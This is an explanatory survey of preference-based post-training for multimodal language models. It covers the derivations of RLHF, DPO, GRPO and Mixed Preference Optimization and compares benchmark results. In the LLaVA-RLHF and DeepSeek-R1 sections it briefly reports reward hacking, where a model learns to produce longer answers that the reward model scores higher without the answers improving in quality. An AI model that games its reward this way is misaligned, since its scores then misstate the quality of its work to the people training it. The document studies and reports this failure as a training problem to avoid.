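# Preference-based post-training of multimodal language models beyond RLHF and DPO

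## Post-training, preference pairs, RLHF and DPO

A multimodal language model takes images, video or audio as input along with text, and answers in text. Pre-training on very large datasets gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes how the model answers, including whether it follows instructions, works through problems in steps, or points out that an object mentioned in a question is not in the photograph. Preference-based post-training does this with preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked chosen and the worse one rejected.

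Two methods for learning from such pairs became standard. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a scoring model to human comparisons and then trains the language model to score highly on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate scoring model. Developers of multimodal models adopted both methods from text-only models, at first mainly to reduce hallucination (statements about the input that the image or video does not support) and later to improve step-by-step reasoning. Many newer methods still use a large part of one or the other.

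### How a multimodal model produces an answer

The usual design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A connector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors together with the text and writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, write this as a composition of functions:

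$$\text{output} = \mathrm{LLM}_\phi\big(\mathrm{Proj}_\omega(\mathrm{Vis}_\psi(X_v)),\; X_q\big)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $X_q$ is the text instruction, and the Greek subscripts stand for the parameters of each part.

The connector can be small. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, it is a single linear layer between CLIP, an image encoder, and Vicuna, a language model. In *Skywork R1V2*, Chris, Wei and colleagues (2025) put a small multilayer network between a 6-billion-parameter encoder and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They found that training the encoder alone gained little, while training the connector, with or without the language model, worked well. They concluded that the bottleneck is aligning the two modalities.

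Gemma 4 12B instead projects raw image patches straight into the language model, without a separate encoder. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model family from Swiss public institutions whose training images are all converted into discrete codes beforehand. The codes come from a list of 131,072 that extends the text vocabulary.

For preference training these differences matter less than one might expect, because every one of these designs defines the same quantity, the probability of an answer $y$ given a text prompt $x$ and an image $v$:

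$$\pi(y \mid x, v) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

The prefix $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The losses below are all functions of this probability, so the formulas for text-only methods need little change to handle images.

### What SFT teaches, and the gap it leaves

Post-training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce good example answers token by token. The loss is the negative log of the probability above, $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$. SFT takes little compute, is stable, and quickly teaches the model the format of a helpful answer.

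During SFT, the prefix $y_{<t}$ always comes from the reference answer (teacher forcing), so the model only practises continuing correct text. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed partly correcting this mismatch by choosing at random, at each training step, whether the network receives the true previous token or one of its own. For current models, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that as the answer grows longer, tiny errors accumulate and carry it further from the training data.

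Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If each token carries a 0.1% chance of a serious slip, a ten-token answer has no slips 99% of the time, while a thousand-token chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before the final answer) has none only 37% of the time. This calculation treats slips as independent, but after one slip the model is continuing a kind of text absent from its training data, which makes another slip more likely.

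Chen and colleagues measured the train-test gap in a multimodal model and found that the difference in accumulated error between given prefixes and self-generated ones grows over the course of the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, think this gap explains why most of the open models they compared did worse when they reasoned before answering. InternVL2-8B, an open multimodal model, scored 58.3 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, when it answered directly and 56.8 when it reasoned first. The train-test gap is a plausible cause, but the scores alone cannot establish it, since a shortage of good reasoning examples in the SFT data would produce the same drop.

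The newer evidence from Apertus 1.5 is more mixed. Xu and colleagues ran SFT on the same conversations with and without written-out reasoning. With reasoning on at test time, the model trained on reasoning did clearly better on vision tasks and gained 7 to 18 points on mathematics, so SFT can teach long reasoning. But the same model lost 12 to 14 points on two tests of instruction following, mostly because about a quarter of its reasoning traces fell into repetition and never finished (repetitive collapse). SFT supplies only good examples, so it has no signal that specifically discourages this failure.

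*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that images add a further difficulty, because whoever writes the reference answer does not know what the model can make out in the picture. If the reference names the town on a blurred road sign, SFT rewards the model for producing a town name whether or not its encoder resolved the letters, which in effect trains it to guess.

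### RLHF, step by step

Preference training starts from answers the model might give, including bad ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard RLHF pipeline as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning.

After SFT, developers sample two answers to each prompt and ask people which is better. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. To turn these verdicts into numbers, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference in scores:

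$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, v) = \frac{e^{r(x,v,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,v,y_w)} + e^{r(x,v,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,v,y_w) - r(x,v,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons show which answer is better but not whether either is good.

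The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network, typically a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers fit it by making the observed choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,v,y_w) - r_\phi(x,v,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the last phase the language model, which at this point goes by the name of policy ($\pi_\theta$), writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term holds the policy close to a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

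$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,v,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v)}\right]$$

The quantity inside the second expectation is the log-ratio, which is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. Without this penalty, the policy would drift toward answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

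Sampling words is discrete, so gradients cannot flow through it. Practitioners therefore optimize the objective with reinforcement learning, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In addition to the policy, reference and reward models, PPO needs a value model that predicts the expected reward, and all four have to fit in memory at once.

### LLaVA-RLHF, the early multimodal case

In September 2023 Sun and colleagues applied this recipe to images with LLaVA-RLHF, by their account the first successful use of RLHF in a multimodal model. GPT-4 had written LLaVA's SFT data, about 150,000 conversations, from text descriptions without access to the images, so some of the answers LLaVA was trained on were wrong about the picture. The team first added human-written question-answer pairs and captions to this data, then collected 10,000 comparisons between sampled answers for about \$3,000. Crowdworkers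 picked the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they tied.

Plain RLHF gave disappointing results. The reward model was built from the same SFT model whose poor understanding of images was the problem, and it often missed hallucinations. It also scored longer answers higher, so training produced longer answers. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it should measure does not.

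Their remedy, Fact-RLHF, gave the reward model human-written image captions or explanations alongside the answer. It also reduced the reward for longer answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality. MMHal-Bench measures how well a model avoids hallucination on 96 questions that the team wrote to elicit errors from the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. MMBench and POPE test general ability and object recognition. Higher scores are better throughout.

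| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the improved data | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

A larger reward model greatly improved the general score but not the hallucination score, which improved only when the reward model was given facts to check answers against. It is unclear how much the captions and the penalties each contributed, because the comparison introduces them together, and the test is small, with 96 questions. General ability fell slightly at this size, although the 13-billion-parameter version improved from 57.5 to 60.1 on MMBench.

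*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes LLaVA-RLHF as the early example of a line of work that VLFeedback and Silkie later scaled up using answers from several vision-language models. Most successors kept the preference pairs but dropped reinforcement learning. According to *DA-DPO* (2026), most multimodal alignment methods use the standard DPO objective.

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same KL-limited objective and solves it on paper. Take one prompt and image, and define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model with the reward:

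$$\pi^*(y \mid x,v) = \frac{1}{Z(x,v)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v)\, e^{\,r(x,v,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x,v)$ normalizes the probabilities so that they sum to one. The RLHF objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x,v) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the policy that RLHF would reach if it optimized its objective perfectly.

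Nobody can compute $Z$, which sums over every possible answer. But taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,v,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v)} + \beta \log Z(x,v)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $\beta \log Z$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the observed choices yields the DPO loss, here with the image included, as Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, write it:

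$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,v)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,v)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If, after some updates, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer −3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

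DPO removes the separate reward model, the value model, and the need to sample answers during training. It keeps the preference pairs, the reference model, the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ and the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its loss therefore still depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, not on their absolute quality. Log-ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one give the same margin as +2 and −3, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which uses a weighted sum of a DPO loss and two others, is partly meant to address this.

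The original experiments used text models of up to 6 billion parameters. Results with images are more mixed. When Zou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with plain DPO as a baseline, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 40.4% to 34.5% on AMBER but rose from 59.2% to 65.8% on MMHal-Bench. One suspected reason is that the model can learn to rank answers from the text while ignoring the image. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) calls this imbalance between modalities a central challenge. It also discusses DPO variants (ORPO, SimPO, KTO) that simplify or generalize the loss.

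### Offline and online training

DPO as first published is an offline method, meaning that it trains on answers collected beforehand. To compute the probability of a recorded answer, it feeds the model that answer's own prefix, exactly as SFT does. Whether DPO helps with the gap that SFT leaves therefore depends on where the answers came from. If the model generated them, it is training on its own kind of text, but most of that benefit is lost if they came from elsewhere or from a much earlier version of the model.

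Online training uses answers that the current policy has just produced. RLHF with PPO works this way, and DPO can too. Xu and colleagues used both offline and online DPO in 2026. Their offline set holds 245,898 pairs, with answers from 24 models. A large language model scored each answer, and the best and worst answers to a prompt formed the pair. In the online form, the policy generates 8 or 12 answers per prompt, a judge model scores them during training, and the DPO loss is computed on the best and worst.

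Online DPO alone was enough for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it produced short, brittle answers, so the team had to run offline DPO first. Preference training raised the average across the development tests from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. The larger model's degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. These results are good evidence about online DPO, but because all the preference data was text, they are only weak evidence of what preferences over images would add.

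### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Some questions have answers that a program can check, and for those a learned reward model is optional. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suits this case well. It drops PPO's value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, each receives a reward $r_i$, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison:

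$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Say the policy writes four answers to a geometry problem, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it in the two wrong ones. GRPO clips the change in each token's probability so that no single update goes too far, and usually adds a KL penalty toward a reference model. (GSPO, a later relative, weights whole answers where GRPO weights tokens.)

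If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Chris and colleagues found that such groups became more common during training with images. Nearly unanimous groups have the opposite problem, because dividing by a small standard deviation can produce a large advantage. With rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, the standard deviation falls to 0.43 and the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions on which the answers hardly vary. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists fixes including Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards prompts with no successful answers.

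The best-known demonstration is text-only. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a base model with GRPO and no SFT, using 16 answers per question and rewards for a correct result in the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Three questions for the newer methods

An algorithm's name only partly describes a training recipe. DPO can be offline or online, and GRPO can take its rewards from a rule or from a reward model. Three questions are more useful for classifying the newer methods.

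Post-training methods differ in who or what judges the answers. LLaVA-RLHF used crowdworkers and a reward model fitted to their choices, Apertus used a larger language model with a scoring guide, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a program that checks the result. Such programs are hard to exploit but only cover questions with a checkable answer. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking. It did use them on general requests for the full DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on that signal risked reward hacking.

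Preference training can use stored answers or fresh ones generated by the current policy. Stored answers can be reused with little extra work. Fresh answers show the policy's current mistakes, but they must be generated and judged throughout training.

Post-training losses differ in what they reward. DPO rewards a margin between two answers, and GRPO rewards a score above the group's average. Other losses reward the quality of an answer judged on its own, the exact wording of a good answer, or a higher probability for the same answer when the image supports it better.

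A method that goes "beyond DPO" often changes one of these and keeps the DPO loss. Online DPO changes only where the answers come from. Zou and colleagues keep the DPO loss and add terms that compare clearer and poorer versions of an image. Wang and colleagues compared the DPO loss with several alternatives and kept it as the preference term of MPO.

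## Mixed Preference Optimization in InternVL2

Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) came out of an attempt by Wang and colleagues in November 2024 to improve InternVL2-8B's reasoning with DPO. The model did slightly worse on MathVista when it wrote out a chain of thought (CoT) before answering. DPO made it more accurate but also caused repetitive collapse. After DPO, 16.4% of its answers were gibberish or repetition with no usable final result. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers cut this to 0.4%. With MPO, which adds a third loss, it was 0.3%.

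The paper does not name the test behind these counts. Its examples of the failure all come from M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning with images across science, mathematics and common sense. On a question about a swimmer's times at two competitions, the DPO model reached the right option in a few steps, then kept writing empty numbered steps until it hit the length limit. On another question, about the temperature of two samples, it alternated between two sentences about mass and kinetic energy.

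### The three losses

MPO trains on preference pairs and minimizes a weighted sum of a preference loss ($p$), a quality loss ($q$) and a generation loss ($g$):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \sum_{i \in \{p,\,q,\,g\}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

The preference and quality losses use the implicit reward from the derivation of DPO, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the rewards are

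$$r_w = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,v)}, \qquad r_l = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,v)}$$

where the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The three losses are then

$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \sigma(r_w - \delta) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(-(r_l - \delta)\big)$$

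$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v)}{|y_w|}$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the ordinary DPO loss, with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ is computed for each answer separately. It trains the policy to give the chosen answer a reward above a threshold $\delta$ and the rejected answer a reward below it, where $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, divided by the answer's length in tokens, $|y_w|$.

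Wang and colleagues set $w_p = 0.8$, $w_q = 0.2$, $w_g = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. They trained all the model's parameters for one pass over the data, in batches of 256, with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. A rate ten times higher made performance drop drastically.

The SFT loss is a surprising addition, since Wang and colleagues blame SFT for the weak chain-of-thought results. They added it to raise the probability of chosen answers, because in their runs DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. It also helps that InternVL2 models wrote the chosen answers in MMPR, the team's dataset of about 3 million pairs, so the SFT loss trains the policy on text much like its own.

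Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, use the same name for an unrelated text-only method. They first train with DPO on pairs that a reward model can easily tell apart, then run PPO on the remaining prompts, using the DPO model as the reference. "Mixed" refers here to the two training stages rather than to the three losses that Wang and colleagues combine.

### Where the quality loss comes from

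The quality loss is Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO). Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, designed it for feedback that arrives as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. They proved that for any pair the BCO loss is larger than the DPO loss, so lowering the first also lowers a ceiling on the second. The proof takes one line of algebra:

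$$(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l}) \;=\; 1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)} + e^{-r_w} + e^{r_l}$$

The log of the left side is the quality loss with $\delta = 0$. The log of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other two terms account for the gap between the two losses. Subtracting $\delta$ from both rewards leaves $r_w - r_l$ unchanged but changes the gap, which is smallest when $\delta$ is midway between the two rewards.

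Jung and colleagues therefore set the shift to an average over all chosen and rejected answers, and update it gradually to keep training stable. They tested this on text models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters. The classifier loss did worse than DPO without the shift, but about as well with it, and better in some cases.

This matters for MPO because $\delta$ is meant to make BCO behave more like DPO, whose loss is unaffected by any change that both rewards share.

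### How DPO can make the chosen answer less likely

Wang and colleagues connect their repetition problem to the 2024 paper on Smaug, a text model that Pal and colleagues trained. According to *MaPPO* (2025), that paper and one by Tajwar and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that the expected DPO update often lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. One small step on the DPO loss then changes the log-probabilities by approximately

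$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx \eta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx \eta c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate and $c = \beta\,\sigma(r_l - r_w)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and the inner product is 1.5. The chosen answer then changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5, in units of $\eta c$. The gap between them has grown by 2, so the loss falls, although both answers have become less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and derives the conditions for it across losses that depend only on a margin.

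Pal and colleagues suspected pairs whose answers differ by only a few edits. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, who call the phenomenon likelihood displacement, tested that idea by training text models on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity. Edit distance did not predict which groups would show a decline. A measure based on the model's internal vectors did. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the two answers. The CHES score is

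$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

which has the same form as the bracket for the chosen answer above, with the sign reversed. Groups with high scores lost probability on their chosen answers, and groups with low scores gained it.

Pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Rejected answers are also longer on average in the roughly 2.5 million MMPR pairs whose questions have a known answer, at 350.5 tokens compared with 300.0 for chosen answers. Displacement is therefore plausible for InternVL2, although Wang and colleagues did not compute CHES scores.

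Losing probability on the chosen answer is harmless if it goes to paraphrases of that answer, which Razin and colleagues think is often the case in general-purpose training. But they also found that it can go to words with the opposite meaning. They trained OLMo-1B, a small text model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

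The same thing happened on a larger scale when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further than the SFT loss did, which suggests that choosing better pairs can be more effective than adding a loss.

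In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how DPO training changes the probability of different outputs in Pythia-410M, another small text model. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90, which makes an answer about 147,000 times less likely, and that of rejected answers fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's own most probable output rose by 5.85.

This concentration on the top output is known as the squeezing effect, and it results from how softmax turns scores into probabilities. If a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a gradient step on the scores (with step size 1) aimed only at lowering the third word's probability changes them to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second word loses more than half its probability even though the step did not target it. In a long answer, the most probable continuation may well be a repeat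 of the previous step, which would fit the loops in InternVL2. Wang and colleagues did not report where the lost probability went, so this explanation is a guess.

Longer training is unlikely to fix the problem. In the text experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

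An SFT loss does help, and work before MPO had already used one for this. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the log-probability of chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose once the loss included an SFT term. Running SFT on the chosen solutions before DPO made the fall more pronounced.

### A worked example

If $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair's log-ratios after some training are −10 for the chosen answer and −30 for the rejected one, the rewards are $r_w = -1$ and $r_l = -3$. The chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference. The table compares this pair with the start of training and with a pair that trained as intended, whose log-ratios are +10 and −10. The last row assumes a chosen answer of 300 tokens.

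| Loss | Start (0, 0) | Healthy pair (+10, −10) | Shared decline (−10, −30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Quality loss, shift 0 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 1.36 |
| Quality loss, shift at the average reward | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Change in SFT loss | 0 | −0.033 | +0.033 |

The DPO loss is the same for the healthy and declining pairs because both have a margin of 2. The quality loss, with a fixed shift of 0, clearly distinguishes them. It is 1.36 for the declining pair, and 1.31 of that comes from the chosen answer, whose reward is below the threshold of 0.

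In MPO, however, the shift moves with the average reward over many pairs. The average reward in the declining pair is −2, and with $\delta = -2$ the quality loss drops to 0.63, the same as for the healthy pair. When the shift equals the average of the two rewards, the quality loss reduces to $-2\log\sigma\big((r_w - r_l)/2\big)$, which depends only on the margin. If the rewards of all answers decline together, the shift can therefore follow them down, and the quality loss stops penalizing the decline. Because the shift lags behind the rewards and averages over many pairs, the quality loss still opposes a sudden decline or one that affects only some of the chosen answers. Wang and colleagues' description of the quality loss as a measure of absolute quality is too strong.

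The SFT loss contains neither a reference nor a shift, so it rises whenever the chosen answer's probability falls. Training depends on gradients, so this loss can matter even though its change of 0.033 is small next to the other numbers. In the declining pair, with the shift at −2, the weighted preference and quality losses together push the chosen answer up with a gradient of 0.015 per unit of log-probability. They push the rejected answer down equally hard, and where the answers overlap, the downward push can be stronger. The SFT loss adds an upward push of $1/300 \approx 0.0033$ on the chosen answer without pushing the rejected answer down.

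The SFT loss's share also grows during training. If the margin $r_w - r_l$ widens from 2 to 5, the combined strength of the other two losses falls to about 0.002, while the strength of the SFT loss stays the same.

### Ten algorithms compared on M3CoT

Wang and colleagues chose the components of MPO by experiment. They used ten algorithms to train InternVL2-8B on preference pairs built from M3CoT's training questions, then measured accuracy on M3CoT with direct answers and with CoT. To save compute, they repeated only five of the ten with an added SFT loss. ORPO includes an SFT loss by design, so its scores are in the right-hand columns, as are MPO's.

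| Method | Difference from DPO | Direct | CoT | Direct, with SFT loss | CoT, with SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 59.3 | 57.0 | | |
| SFT on chosen answers | no rejected answers | 65.7 | 68.5 | | |
| DPO | | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| RSO | hinge loss instead of the sigmoid | 74.2 | 74.3 | | |
| IPO | controls the size of the gap to limit overfitting | 72.8 | 73.1 | | |
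| cDPO | assumes that some labels are wrong | 76.2 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| RobustDPO | corrects the loss for wrong labels | 75.1 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| BCO | classifies each answer separately | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| SPPO | moves rewards toward fixed targets | 66.2 | 67.4 | | |
| AOT | compares whole distributions of rewards | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| TR-DPO | updates the reference every few steps | 75.9 | 66.8 | | |
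| ORPO | has no reference model | | | 66.6 | 73.9 |
| MPO | adds a BCO and an SFT loss | | | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Most of the preference methods beat SFT by a wide margin, so the rejected answers carry useful information. However, plain DPO left the model 3.1 points worse with CoT than without it, which was the problem the researchers wanted to solve. With an SFT loss added to DPO, the model scored 2.5 points better with CoT than without it.

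Wang and colleagues conclude that the SFT loss is the key to better CoT reasoning. Their results support this for DPO, RobustDPO and AOT, whose CoT scores rose by 6.2, 3.8 and 2.0 points when the loss was added. BCO's score did not change, and cDPO's fell by 2.6. CoT's advantage over direct answering grew for all five methods, but for cDPO only because the direct-answer score fell even more.

BCO is the more interesting exception. It scored 78.4 with CoT and no SFT loss, 5.7 points above DPO and within a point of MPO. Combining DPO and BCO, again without an SFT loss, scored 78.5. Judging answers separately may therefore prevent much of the damage, even with a moving shift. However, the unparsable-answer counts do not cover BCO, so its rate of repetitive collapse is unknown. DPO combined with cDPO scored 67.1 with CoT, below either one alone, but adding an SFT loss raised the score to 78.4.

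The comparison also led the team to recommend keeping the reference model frozen. TR-DPO, which updates it during training, did as well as DPO on direct answers but lost 9.1 points when it used CoT. One possible reason is that each update moves the log-ratios back toward zero, so earlier drops in a chosen answer's probability no longer count and later drops are measured from the lower level. With CoT, ORPO, which has no reference model, scored 5.0 points below DPO with an SFT loss.

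The evidence for this recommendation is thin because it comes from one run of each method in one setting. ORPO differs from DPO in more than its lack of a reference model, and it still beat plain DPO with CoT by 1.2 points. The team did not try adding an SFT loss to TR-DPO, which might have fixed TR-DPO as it fixed DPO. The finding also covers only reference updates made every few steps within a run, so it does not rule out updating the reference between separate rounds of training.

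### How much MPO adds to DPO with an SFT loss

On M3CoT, the full MPO loss scores 0.2 points higher than DPO with an SFT loss when the model uses CoT, and 1.3 points higher when it answers directly. Wang and colleagues also trained three versions of InternVL2-8B on the whole MMPR dataset and compared them on eight tests. Among these, MathVision covers competition-style mathematics with images, MMVet and LLaVA-Bench cover general question answering, and three others measure hallucination.

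| Test | DPO + SFT loss | BCO + SFT loss | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| MathVision | 23.4 | 18.8 | 25.7 |
| MMVet | 58.3 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 74.1 | 78.6 | 76.7 |
| POPE | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| CRPE | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

MPO scores higher than DPO with an SFT loss on five tests and lower on three, including M3CoT. Its clearest advantages are 2.3 points on MathVision and 2.6 on LLaVA-Bench, but it scores 2.1 points lower on MMVet. The tables give one score per method and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of this size could be noise. The two methods also produce unparsable answers at similar rates (0.3% and 0.4%).

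Most of the improvement over plain DPO therefore comes from the SFT loss. A further test supports this: when the team cut the SFT weight $w_g$ from 1 to 0.01 and changed nothing else, the model again did worse with CoT than without. The quality loss may add a small benefit in mathematics, but the experiments don't establish it.

### Results for InternVL2-8B and InternVL2-76B

InternVL2-8B scores 67.0 on MathVista after MPO, up from 58.3 and close to the 67.5 of InternVL2-76B, a model almost ten times larger. The 67.0 is for CoT answers, while the 58.3 is for direct answers. The next table gives results for both settings before and after training, along with a baseline that received SFT on the chosen answers from the same data.

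| Test | Setting | InternVL2-8B | After SFT | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | Direct | 59.3 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| | CoT | 57.0 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | Direct | 58.3 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| | CoT | 56.8 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| MMVet | Direct | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.1 |
| | CoT | 54.7 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| POPE | Direct | 86.9 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| | CoT | 82.9 | 84.0 | 88.1 |

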